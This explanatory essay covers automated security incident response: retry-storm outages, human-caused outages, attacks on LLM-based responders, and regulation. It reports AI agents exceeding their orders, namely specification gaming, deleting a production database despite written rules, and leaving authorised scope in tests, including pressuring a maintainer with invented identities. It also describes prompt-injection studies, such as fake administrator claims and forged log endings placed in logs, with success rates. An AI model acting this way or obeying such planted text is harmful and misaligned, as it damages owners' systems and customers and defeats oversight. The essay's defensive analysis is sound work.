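A metastable failure is an outage that continues after its original cause has gone. It needs a trigger, such as a brief slowdown, and a feedback loop that keeps the outage going.

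*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines retry storms, a common kind of metastable failure in which programs repeat unanswered requests and the repeats keep the server too busy to answer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that can normally handle 300 requests a second. It receives 280, slows down briefly, and then receives 560 because every client sends its request twice. The overload continues even after the cause of the slowdown is gone. The paper also cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, which found that retries helped sustain more than half of them.

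A security system can add a second loop, because retries look like an attack. Suppose the shop receives its usual 300 orders a minute, and its servers try each connection up to four times if they get no answer. One detector raises an alert when a machine makes more than 1,000 connection attempts a minute to another. At 02:00 the application server reads much of the database to produce a monthly sales report, and another detector mistakes this for theft. Like the solver from Turin, the shop's system lets a new denial override an old permission, even when that permission is for orders.

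| Time | Alert | What the system does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Possible data theft | Blocks the application server from the database | The application server makes 1,200 attempts a minute instead of 300 |
| 02:02 | The application server is flooding the database | Isolates the application server | The web server gets no answers and also makes 1,200 attempts a minute |
| 02:04 | The web server is flooding the application server | Isolates the web server | Customers get no answer and keep reloading the page |
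| 02:06 | Thousands of addresses are sending repeated requests | Blocks those addresses | Customers stay locked out even if the servers return |

Only the first alert wrongly flagged normal business activity as a threat. The later alerts correctly reported unusual traffic, but the system had caused that traffic with its first block. Together, the later alerts also look like an intruder moving from server to server. A rule that requires several signals before acting therefore wouldn't help when the signals all result from that block.

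By 02:04, removing the first block would no longer reopen the shop, because the application server would still be isolated. If the system renews its blocks while the alerts continue, the retries will keep the blocks in place.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) summarises the usual classification, in which the loop either adds load or reduces capacity. At the shop, retries add load and blocks reduce capacity.

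If each wrong block leads on average to g further wrong blocks, and g is less than 1, the expected total from one mistake is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

With g at 0.5, one mistake produces two blocks on average, and with g at 0.9 it produces ten. If every wrong block leads to another, as in the table, the chain continues until nothing is left to block.

The loop breaks if the system is not allowed to make a second change to the shop's internal traffic until the first has passed its trial order. Here the trial order fails, so the firewall restores the old rules at 02:02 and the application server can reach the database again. The flooding alert may still arrive, but the system has to check it again before acting, and by then the traffic has begun to return to normal. The shop loses about 600 orders, or two minutes' worth.

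A cap of one block an hour would also stop the chain, but by itself it would leave the first wrong block in place until somebody removed it. Ignoring all retries that follow a block would be more dangerous, because an intruder's program often retries too. Allowing only one change at a time could give a real intruder on a second server two extra minutes. The shop could reduce that risk by still letting the system block outside addresses during the test.

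AWS had a similar loop several hours after it restored DynamoDB. Its load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, use a program that removes any machine failing a health check. The program began checking new machines before their network connections were ready. Working machines failed one check and passed the next, so the program kept removing them and putting them back. This overloaded the program and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failover and removed more capacity.

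AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers ended it at 9:36 by switching off automatic failover. The company then planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during such a failover.

### Outages that people cause

Changes made by people also cause outages, sometimes with worse consequences. On 18 September 2025, engineers upgraded a firewall for Optus, an Australian telephone company, without first redirecting the calls that passed through it. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that around 75% of more than 600 emergency calls through the affected part of the network failed, and that the outage has been linked to multiple deaths.

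Human approval didn't prevent the mistake in Optus's firewall upgrade. Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose and approved the wrong method, according to RNZ (2025). Three Nokia engineers reviewed that method, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). Measurements looked normal after the upgrade because nobody was specifically monitoring emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. An automatic test call would probably have revealed the fault within minutes instead of 13 hours.

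Staff can make similar mistakes when they respond to a security problem by hand. In February 2025, a Cloudflare employee handling a report of one phishing site accidentally disabled the company's whole file storage service for 59 minutes. A month later, Cloudflare staff gave new credentials to a development copy of that service and deleted the old ones, which locked the live service out of its storage. An automatic replacement could fail in the same way when it changes credentials.

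Surveys suggest that human error commonly contributes to data centre outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on surveys of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres. Of 220 respondents, 92% said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and about three in ten called it a major contributor. In a related question, 59% said staff had failed to follow procedures. Among 122 respondents who named common causes of major network outages, 41% chose failures in configuration or change management, and 8% chose corrupted firewall rules or routing tables.

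Cloud companies' own records also list configuration problems as a common cause of outages. In *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), configuration errors account for most of the Microsoft and Google cloud outages with a known cause, although the companies gave no cause for 46% of outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) attributes 24.5% of incidents to configuration problems. Just over half of these were incorrect settings, typically human mistakes.

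These figures count how many outages involved human error but not how many human changes went well, so they don't show that software would do better. Since people also write the automation, even the AWS failure could count as human error. A fair comparison would need the failure rate per change for engineers and for automatic responders working on similar networks, and none of these sources measures those rates.

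An automatic system might cause more outages than an engineer even if a smaller share of its changes fail, because it makes more changes. Suppose an engineer makes 20 firewall changes a month and one in 100 causes an outage. That is one outage every five months. A system that makes 1,000 changes a month and causes an outage with one in 1,000 would cause one every month, five times as many as the engineer.

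Software also spreads a mistake faster than a person does. An engineer updating 50 firewalls may hear complaints after the third and stop, but a program may update all 50 before anyone complains. Donnellan and colleagues warn that errors can spread faster and further as data centres become more automated. But software can reverse a change just as quickly once a person or program detects the fault. At Cloudflare, the correction reached the whole network in about a minute.

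Automatic changes probably differ most from human ones in how many organisations fail together. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of an outage from a bad firewall change on any given night. If their engineers make mistakes independently, three or more companies will have an outage on about 8% of nights. If all 100 use the same vendor's system and the only risk is a shared fault, they will all have an outage at once on about 1% of nights.

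The average is one outage a night in both cases, but a shared failure is much harder to repair. All 100 companies would call the same support line at once, and none could send its customers to a competitor that was still working. A vendor can reduce this risk by updating the companies in groups, if it waits long enough between groups to notice a fault.

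## How the system can be deceived or exceed its orders

The four outages were accidents, but an attacker could cause one on purpose. If a system acts on alerts without an analyst, anyone who can influence the alerts has some control over its actions. An attacker could close the invented shop by tricking its responder into blocking the customers, without having to break into the firewall.

### Forged evidence

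Detectors examine traffic and logs, and outsiders supply much of both. The sender of a packet can put somebody else's address in the source field. A person trying to log in chooses the user name that the server records. An attacker can therefore fake evidence against an innocent party, such as the shop's card-payment company, to make the shop's system block it.

In 2007 Daniel Cid showed in *Log injection* that a stranger could easily trick three free programs, DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban, into blocking any address. The programs read a server's login records and blocked addresses with too many failures. Those records included text that visitors had typed, and the programs' search patterns were loose enough to mistake an address in that text for the visitor's own. DenyHosts also accepted a word meaning "all addresses", so by default five attempts could lock everyone out of remote login.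 Cid had written a competing program, but the Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers accepted his finding and fixed their patterns.

GCVE's *CVE-2013-2178*, a vulnerability record, describes the same kind of mistake in the patterns that later versions of Fail2ban used for web server logs. A reply to Cid on the Full Disclosure mailing list called programs like Fail2ban fundamentally flawed, because even ordinary users of a machine can usually write their own log entries. Stricter patterns don't help when a user has made up the whole entry.

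An attacker can also forge the replies that a detector receives from an outside service. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who sits between a security product and its online malware database. Forged replies made one scanner list every file it checked as malicious, including parts of the Chrome browser. Another product failed to report a malicious program that it normally deleted at once.

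Accuracy measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to accuracy when an opponent is forging alerts. After two checks, the detector in the base-rate example produced about 9 real alerts a day and 10 false ones, so 47% were real. If an opponent forges 200 more alerts a day that pass both checks, only 9 in 219 are real, or about 4%. That is below the 7% needed to justify even the mild step of blocking one outside address, but the responder would still act as if 47% were real. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the company Dariel suggests that leaders might accept one or two percent of automatic actions being false positives. That may be reasonable for accidental errors, but an opponent would deliberately cause the most damaging ones.

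One defence is to limit what a report can do. *REMOTEGATE* (2017) describes a design in which servers can ask a gateway to block attackers. According to the paper, the gateway has no general way to tell a faked attack from a real one, so it lets a server block only traffic to itself. The gateway also sends its reply to the server's real address, so an impostor can't complete the request. The shop could similarly block an address only after that address has completed a two-way connection, which is hard to do from a forged address.

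A list of protected traffic would keep the responder from blocking the card-payment company, but an opponent who learns that the company's addresses are never blocked has a good reason to attack from them. An opponent can also provoke a harmful block without forgery. Thousands of customers may share one address belonging to a mobile phone network, and an opponent with a phone on that network can attack the shop from it. The alert would be correct, but blocking the address would cut off the customers who share it.

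### Text that a model reads as an instruction

An LLM agent receives both its orders and its evidence as text. Xu and colleagues call the failure to keep the two apart "instruction boundary collapse." Prompt injection is the planting of text that exploits this failure. Usually the attacker has to get the text into a web page or document that the model will read later. In security work, the attack itself delivers the text, because the defender's logs record it. Decoys, which are fake resources meant to attract intruders, increase the exposure because, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out, an intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read the result.

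Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added text meant to mislead the model to synthetic log entries and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack harmless, but false claims to be a security administrator did so 68% of the time. When the model had to summarise an entry, fake formatting that appeared to end the log and give a verdict succeeded 96% of the time, mostly by causing it to omit or play down the attack.

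The strongest defence, which marked the log fields as untrusted and restricted the model to fixed answers, cut the tricks' average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8%. But the false administrator trick succeeded more often against this defence (33%) than against marking the fields alone (15%). When the task was to recommend a response, it still led the model to advise doing nothing about a real attack 20% of the time.

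The model in that experiment could only give advice. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that could issue commands while investigating faults in a cloud system. Each model read 32 logs or reports containing planted commands, five times each, and ten harmless ones. The test software intercepted every command before it ran. The results below are for five of the models when their instructions allowed them to fix problems.

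| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued a dangerous command on a harmless log |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The most effective planted texts looked like routine repair notes with a made-up procedure number. Microsoft's prompt-injection filter caught one of the 32 and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log.

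Some of these models were already old when Shah tested them in April 2026, and newer ones may resist better. But zero successes in 160 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and each extra request costs almost nothing. A model that resists the exact command can still be unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials, apparently influenced by the text it had refused to follow.

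An attacker can also plant a false diagnosis instead of a command. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that repair faults in computer systems. On a test copy of a social network, their program sent 120 faulty requests as an outsider, and its text ended up in 29 records. The errors set off an alarm, which started the agent. The agent, running on GPT-4o, read the planted explanation and adopted its remedy, which was to install software from a source the attacker chose. It also added the server's true version number to its report, which made the false diagnosis more convincing to anyone reviewing it, so an approval step might not have stopped the attack.

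AIOpsShield removes user-supplied text from the records before the agent reads them. In its developers' tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its job. This works because operations staff rarely need a visitor's exact words to find a fault, but security responders often do, because a request's wording may be the only evidence of how an intruder got in.

Another approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to limit the consequences. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, let a model choose only from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. A separate program checks the format of the target and writes the command. An attacker can't make such a system run whatever command they like, but could still trick it into blocking a customer's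 address, because that address would pass the format check.

Their model also made poor choices from the list. When the simulated intruder used a valid account, the model proposed four times to block the intruder's address and never proposed disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues count the intrusion as contained because blocking is a permitted action, but the intruder would have kept a working account.

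The same system has a filter in front of the model, which raised the share of planted texts caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly stopped only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. However, the median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. Lines that the filter stops never reach the model, so an attacker could hide an attack by adding an obvious injection to it. To prevent this, the system should treat each stopped line as an alert. Every action in the live test waited for human approval, and the researchers recommend keeping a person involved or adding a delay.

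A criminal group known as TeamPCP has used prompt injection against security scanners built on language models, according to a report by the security company Mandiant that is summarised in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The summary doesn't give a success rate.

### Alarms that use up servers and money

Flooding a defender with false alarms is an old attack. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) cites an FBI warning from March 2001 about Stick, a tool that set off so many alarms that real ones would be lost. The attack works because the channel between a detector and its operator has a fixed capacity. *RADAMS* (2021) models an operator who may abandon one inspection because a newer alert has arrived.

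An opponent can exhaust an automatic responder's resources by triggering it repeatedly. Suppose an opponent can produce the evidence that makes the shop's system replace its web server, and does so whenever a new one enters service. Each build takes 8 minutes, and the system keeps each old server as evidence. If the shop's cloud account allows 50 servers and 4 are in use, the system will reach the limit after 46 replacements, or about six hours. The bill would be modest, but if a real intruder then took over the database server, the system couldn't build another.

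No published incident seems to involve an attacker exhausting an automatic responder in this way. The best indication of the possible cost comes from a fault with no attacker. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

Spending limits and caps on the number of actions are one defence. Koutidis and colleagues limit the actions in each cycle and impose a waiting period before the system repeats the same response to the same target. But an attacker can deliberately trigger a cap. If the shop's system stops after two replacements in an hour and leaves the server isolated, an attacker can close the shop with three forged alarms. If it leaves the server running instead, the attacker can use up the allowance with false alarms and then break in.

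The system could call an analyst when it reaches the cap, but an opponent could then try to exhaust the analyst with alarms. Grouping related alarms helps, because the analyst gets one call instead of 200. *Strategic Alert Throttling* describes a similar method, which holds back alerts until they fit a threatening sequence of steps. This works less well against an opponent who knows which sequences are classed as threatening.

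### The responder's own credentials

The shop's responder needs accounts that can change the firewall, build and isolate servers, and replace passwords. An intruder who steals those credentials can open a path through the network instead of having to find one. The theft may also go unnoticed for some time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate.

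There doesn't appear to be a public report of anyone stealing a security responder's credentials, but other thefts suggest fairly strongly that it could happen. TeamPCP stole credentials for AI services, according to Help Net Security, and at Hugging Face a single stolen password gave attackers administrator rights over several clusters.

The shop can make each account less useful to a thief by dividing the permissions among several accounts. An account that can add deny rules to the firewall but not allow rules couldn't be used to open a path. A thief could still use it to block all traffic, though, and the responder couldn't remove rules it had added by mistake, so the firewall would have to delete expired rules itself. Credentials that expire after a few minutes limit how long someone can use a copied one, but an intruder who controls the machine that requests them can keep getting new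 ones.

The language model doesn't need to hold any credentials. In the design by Koutidis and colleagues, the model only names an action and other software carries it out, so an attacker who injected a request to reveal a password would get none from the model's instructions. The machine that runs that software becomes the main target. If an intruder takes it over, the shop can't rely on the responder to isolate itself, so the administrators need a separate account that can switch the responder off.

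### The confused deputy

An attacker doesn't need to steal the responder's credentials if they can get the responder to use those credentials for them. In an invented example from the Five Eyes guidance, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on an organisation's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

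The insider wasn't in the privileged IT group and had no right to delete the logs, but the devices checked only whether the agent had permission, which it did. Security specialists call a trusted system that uses its privileges for someone who lacks them a confused deputy. The insider forged no evidence and stole no password, and the log of the deletion would list the agent.

According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's testers convinced a real company's AI assistant, which managed code, that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it access to an outside account that they controlled, and it copied sensitive internal code to that account. A list of permitted destinations didn't prevent the transfer because the company had approved the website that hosted the account.

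The usual remedy is to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's. This check would have saved the firewall logs, as would the guidance's advice to give agents no write access to logs. Checking the requester's rights works less well for a responder that starts from an alert, because nobody has made a request and the person who caused the alert may be the intruder. The organization can still require that text in an alert never expands the responder's permissions. If a log entry contains a claim that an administrator approved opening port 22 to the internet, the responder should look for the approval in a system that outsiders can't write to.

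### Overreach without an attacker

A system can also go beyond its orders when nobody is deceiving it. If its goal leaves out something its owners care about, it may reach the goal by means they never authorised, which researchers call specification gaming. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require restarts.

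*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) found a related problem in a network defender trained on the score used in the CAGE competitions. The program earned the highest score of the defenders compared, without breaking any rule, by protecting the operational server while failing to defend other critical machines. Despite its score, the network did about as badly on the researchers' own measure of resilience as it did with a defender that only watched.

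In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An automated responder told to end an incident quickly could take similar shortcuts, such as disabling every account that might be involved or using a stolen password found in the evidence to log in to the intruder's machine.

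Written prohibitions don't reliably stop an AI agent from exceeding its orders. When PocketOS questioned the coding agent that had deleted its database, the agent quoted the rule it had broken, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that such rules are not enforceable controls. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products to address this problem, and its count doesn't show how many agents worked properly.

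### How far tests of attack skills apply to a defender

In 2026 several developers and evaluators reported that models had left their authorised scope during tests of attack skills. The cases included OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the three intrusions that Anthropic found in its own test runs, and an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, an ITWeb article by the security vendor Arctic Wolf, reports that the institute ran the evaluation more than 100 times and that an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In one of those 10, the agent invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

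These rates don't carry over to a defensive responder, because the testers had told the models to attack and OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards. A responder has a different task, its owner has no reason to remove the safeguards, and most of its work involves familiar steps on machines it has permission to change.

But the agents in those tests had to break out of a closed environment before they could harm anyone, whereas a responder starts on a live network with administrator rights. A responder with a much weaker tendency to overreach could therefore do as much damage.

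Shah's harmless logs are closer to a responder's normal work. The models had an ordinary repair task, and nobody had planted anything malicious. Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command that Shah's software classed as dangerous in 9 of 50 trials, and Llama 3.3 did so in 22. Some logs described completed repairs, to test whether a model would repeat them. The software identified danger by simple patterns, and the models had permission to fix problems, so some of these commands may have been defensible. When the instructions said to investigate but not repair, none of the eight models issued any such command on the harmless logs. That instruction would also prevent a responder from making repairs, but the shop could use it for an agent that only gathers evidence.

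### What still works against a fixed script

Using no language model would avoid some of these risks. Slankamenac points out that firewalls and fixed playbooks have acted without approval for years, and that a script can't be persuaded to do anything. A false administrator's note has no effect on a program that only counts failed logins, and a script doesn't look for an unauthorised way to reach its goal.

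The programs that Cid deceived were fixed scripts, however. They had no language to misunderstand, and a stranger's text still decided whom they blocked.

| Attack | Against a fixed script | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forged evidence | Works | The model may notice that the evidence doesn't fit, or may believe a better story |
| Planted text | Works only if the script extracts its data carelessly | Ordinary sentences can work too |
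| Repeated false alarms | Work | Each alarm costs more to read |
| Stolen credentials | Work | Little, if the permissions are the same |
| Confused deputy | Works if the script doesn't check who is asking | There are many more ways to ask |
| Overreach | The script may apply its rule where its author never meant it to | The model may invent a new action |

Trained policies that read no text fall between the two. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers misled such policies with false signals, but the attackers already controlled part of the network.

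The script's advantage is that an engineer can repair it. Once someone has corrected a loose pattern, the trick that exploited it fails every time, and a test can confirm this. Defences against prompt injection have so far only lowered the success rate of attacks, so an attacker who keeps trying may still get through.

The tradeoff is that the script can't read context and choose between actions, which Slankamenac says a model can do. A maintenance note saying that tonight's strange traffic is a planned backup could stop a model from blocking the shop's database, while a script would ignore the note. An intruder would therefore have reason to write a false one.

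## Who answers for the action, and what authorities require

At 02:40, the analyst at the invented shop asked for approval and waited 40 minutes for an answer, but afterwards it was clear who had decided to close the shop. If software disconnects the web server by itself, the owner, the customers and possibly a regulator will still want to know whose decision it was. Security agencies and European lawmakers have partly answered this question, though mostly for other uses of AI.

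### The Five Eyes guidance

The most detailed advice, which is not binding, is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents, according to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

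The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the agencies want approval or review wherever a mistake would be serious, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log before it proceeds.

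An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and call a human reviewer. This suits an agent that approves invoices, because a late invoice does little harm. But if the shop's responder stops, the intruder keeps working, so the default is only as safe as the arrangements for reaching a reviewer at any hour.

A strict reading of the guidance rules out much of both actions for an LLM agent. Changing the firewall of a live business during an attack is not a low-risk task. Rebuilding a server is a kind of system reset, and wiping the old one deletes records that investigators need. The term "network egress" is less clear. It means traffic leaving the network, and the agencies were probably thinking of agents that send data out. A firewall rule that opens a path to the internet would need approval on any reading, but the egress requirement may not cover a rule that closes one, since that reduces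 egress.

### Whether people can give permission in advance

A looser reading would let the shop grant standing authorisation for small, reversible actions. The Five Eyes guidance offers some support for this. If operators decide when approval is necessary, they can decide that some actions don't need it. The agencies also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and widening an agent's autonomy in stages. For actions with moderate stakes they suggest approval by several agents, adding a human only when the stakes are high.

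This looser reading would let an operator call almost anything low-risk. Blocking one address for an hour is a small action, but an agent that can write any firewall rule has wide access to a critical system, which the agencies say an agent should never have. The reading therefore works only if the agent's account can take only the small action.

| Action by an LLM agent at the shop | Strict reading | Looser reading |
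|---|---|---|
| Block 203.0.113.50 for an hour | Needs approval | Can run alone |
| Build a new web server that receives no customers yet | Arguably low-risk | Can run alone within a budget |
| Cut the web server off from customers | Needs approval | Needs approval, because it closes the shop |
| Send customers to the new server | Needs approval | Doubtful, because the intruder may hold the only server to go back to |
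| Wipe the old server or restore the database | Needs approval | Needs approval |

The guidance does not cover fixed scripts. The agencies define an agent as a system that relies on an AI model to interpret its situation and decide what to do, and they write mainly about language models. A script that blocks any address a detector flags has no such model, and neither does the solver from Turin. The guidance does apply if a language model chooses when to run the script, because the model is then making the decision.

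Oddly, this means that whether the same block on the same address needs approval depends on which kind of software chose it. The distinction makes some sense, since nobody can persuade a script to take a different action. But a script with too many permissions can shut the shop down just as completely. The shop would do better to sort its actions by the harm they can do and apply the same approvals to scripts.

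### Australia's more encouraging advice

Later the same month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published guidance for security leaders who want to use AI in defence. It lists more automation as one way to keep up with attackers, and describes AI running several response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

The directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", which is close to a definition of standing authorisation. In the same list, it also asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and every firewall rule changes a system's state. If that phrase covered every change, an agent could only read without approval, and requiring its autonomous actions to be reversible would be pointless. The two recommendations are consistent only if small, preapproved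 changes are exempt from the second.

The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter about replacement. It says AI may start automatic recovery, but a person should approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as system restoration and data rollback. At the shop, that would include restoring the database snapshot and wiping the old server. An agent could probably build a clean server next to the old one without approval, since that destroys nothing. For uncertain cases, the directorate wants AI to propose containment and a person to review it.

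The attack on Hugging Face didn't change this position much. In a 24 July notice prompted by the attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. Its conditions were much the same as in May: starting with lower-risk uses, setting approval points for riskier ones, and expanding autonomy only as assurance improves. Like the Five Eyes guidance, the notice also recommends being able to interrupt an agent mid-task, which the shop would need if its responder began isolating one server after another.

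### Systems that run physical equipment

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines, so wrongly blocking their traffic can injure someone. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

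Most of the document is about AI that helps run a plant, for example by predicting when a generator will fail, so applying it to incident response requires some inference. Suppose a water company has one firewall between its offices and its plant, and another between the operators' screens and the pumps. Blocking an office laptop at the first firewall leaves the pumps running normally, but blocking traffic at the second may stop an operator from seeing or correcting the water pressure, which is close to controlling the equipment.

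CISA and its partners also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving an AI system permanent access into it. Under such a design, a responder could read alerts from outside but could not rewrite the plant's inner firewalls. The agencies warn that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice them. They also want operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, which is presumably very low for intrusions into a water plant.

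### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because of how people use it or because it is part of a regulated product, and these two tests give different results for cybersecurity tools.

Annex III of the Act lists the uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, such as fire alarm controls in a data centre. Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, keep the exclusion, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The word "solely" could matter, because if a water company's software detects intruders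 and also regulates pressure, its maker can't rely on the exclusion.

For products, the European Commission sets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the draft guidelines specifically mention cybersecurity systems as potentially in scope here.

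European Union lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. But the amended definition, printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its stated purpose, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out. An automated responder built into an industrial robot might therefore qualify if it could cut off the emergency stop by wrongly blocking traffic.

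The shop's responder almost certainly isn't high-risk, because its mistakes lose orders but don't injure anyone. Neither of the Act's tests depends on how independently a system acts, so removing the analyst doesn't by itself make a tool high-risk. Crowell & Moring's statement that the Act already classifies "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk is therefore too broad.

For systems that do qualify, the duties for the uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The duties for regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines*.

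### NIS2 and DORA

Two older EU laws affect automatic response more directly, because they apply whether or not a system uses AI. The NIS2 directive covers essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. The DORA regulation covers banks and other financial firms. The provisions below are from the versions adopted in 2022.

Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and requires national law to allow managers to be held liable for breaches. A board that lets software isolate servers is therefore responsible for that policy, even if it never hears about a particular server. Article 23 requires the organisation to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that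 notification.

NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data and services, so an incident can occur without an attacker. If a hospital's automated response system wrongly cuts off access to patient records for a day, the hospital may have to report the outage. Its final report would have to describe the incident in detail and give the likely root cause, which is hard without a good log of what the system did.

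DORA is more specific about changes. Article 9 requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their systems, including changes to security settings. An automatic firewall rule is such a change, but the article doesn't settle whether approving a class of rules in advance counts as approving each one. The Commission's more detailed 2024 rules provide for approving emergency changes afterwards, which suggests that approval needn't always come first. Article 9 also mentions, as an option, automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during an attack. A bank that lets software disconnect a server is therefore doing something the law provides for, as long as it can document the change.

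DORA also makes the firm's management ultimately responsible for technology risk, and Article 17 requires firms to record all technology-related incidents. Both duties still apply when a firm buys the responder from a vendor.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the shop's responder mistakes the card-payment company's server for an intruder's and blocks it for an hour. At 300 orders a minute, that interrupts 18,000 orders. The vendor whose detector raised the false alert, the shop engineer who left the payment company off the protected list, and the head of operations who approved the policy all contributed to the loss.

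D3 Security's *The 3 a.m. Question* says that the organisation that deployed the system stays liable. D3 sells such systems, so this position serves its interests. It is still sensible for a shop, for example, to assume that it is liable to its customers, because they have a contract with the shop and none with the maker of its firewall software. Whether the shop can recover anything from the vendor depends largely on the contract between them.

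Such contracts may not settle who is liable, as a dispute over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 shows. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against the company. The judge did not decide who must pay, and because the case concerns a faulty update, it is of little help in predicting how a court would treat a responder that worked as designed on a false alert.

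The agencies mostly tell organisations to settle responsibility beforehand. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that they define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. Such a policy can specify which manager answers to the board, but it can't stop a customer from claiming damages. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors who is accountable when their AI makes an error. The shop should get the answer written into the contract, along with who pays if an update changes how the responder behaves. It should also check its insurance policy, because cover for an attack might not extend to an outage its own software caused when there was no attack.

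### A person, a record and an expiry date

The Australian Signals Directorate wants accountability to remain with "the human cyber defender". When nobody approved the action, this could make the wrong person accountable. The night analyst at the shop didn't choose the responder, couldn't change its limits and may have been reading another alert when it acted. The person who answers for an automatic action should be the one who granted the permission and can withdraw it.

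That person also needs a record of what happened. The Five Eyes guidance describes several agents working on one task, each making part of the decision, so that nobody can tell which one caused the error. To reconstruct a block, the shop would need the alert and the evidence behind it, the versions of the detector and the model, the permission the system relied on, the exact command, the test results and the time of any reversal. Without the version numbers, it couldn't show that the vendor's update the day before had caused the mistake. CISA and its partners add that an AI system should appear in logs under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

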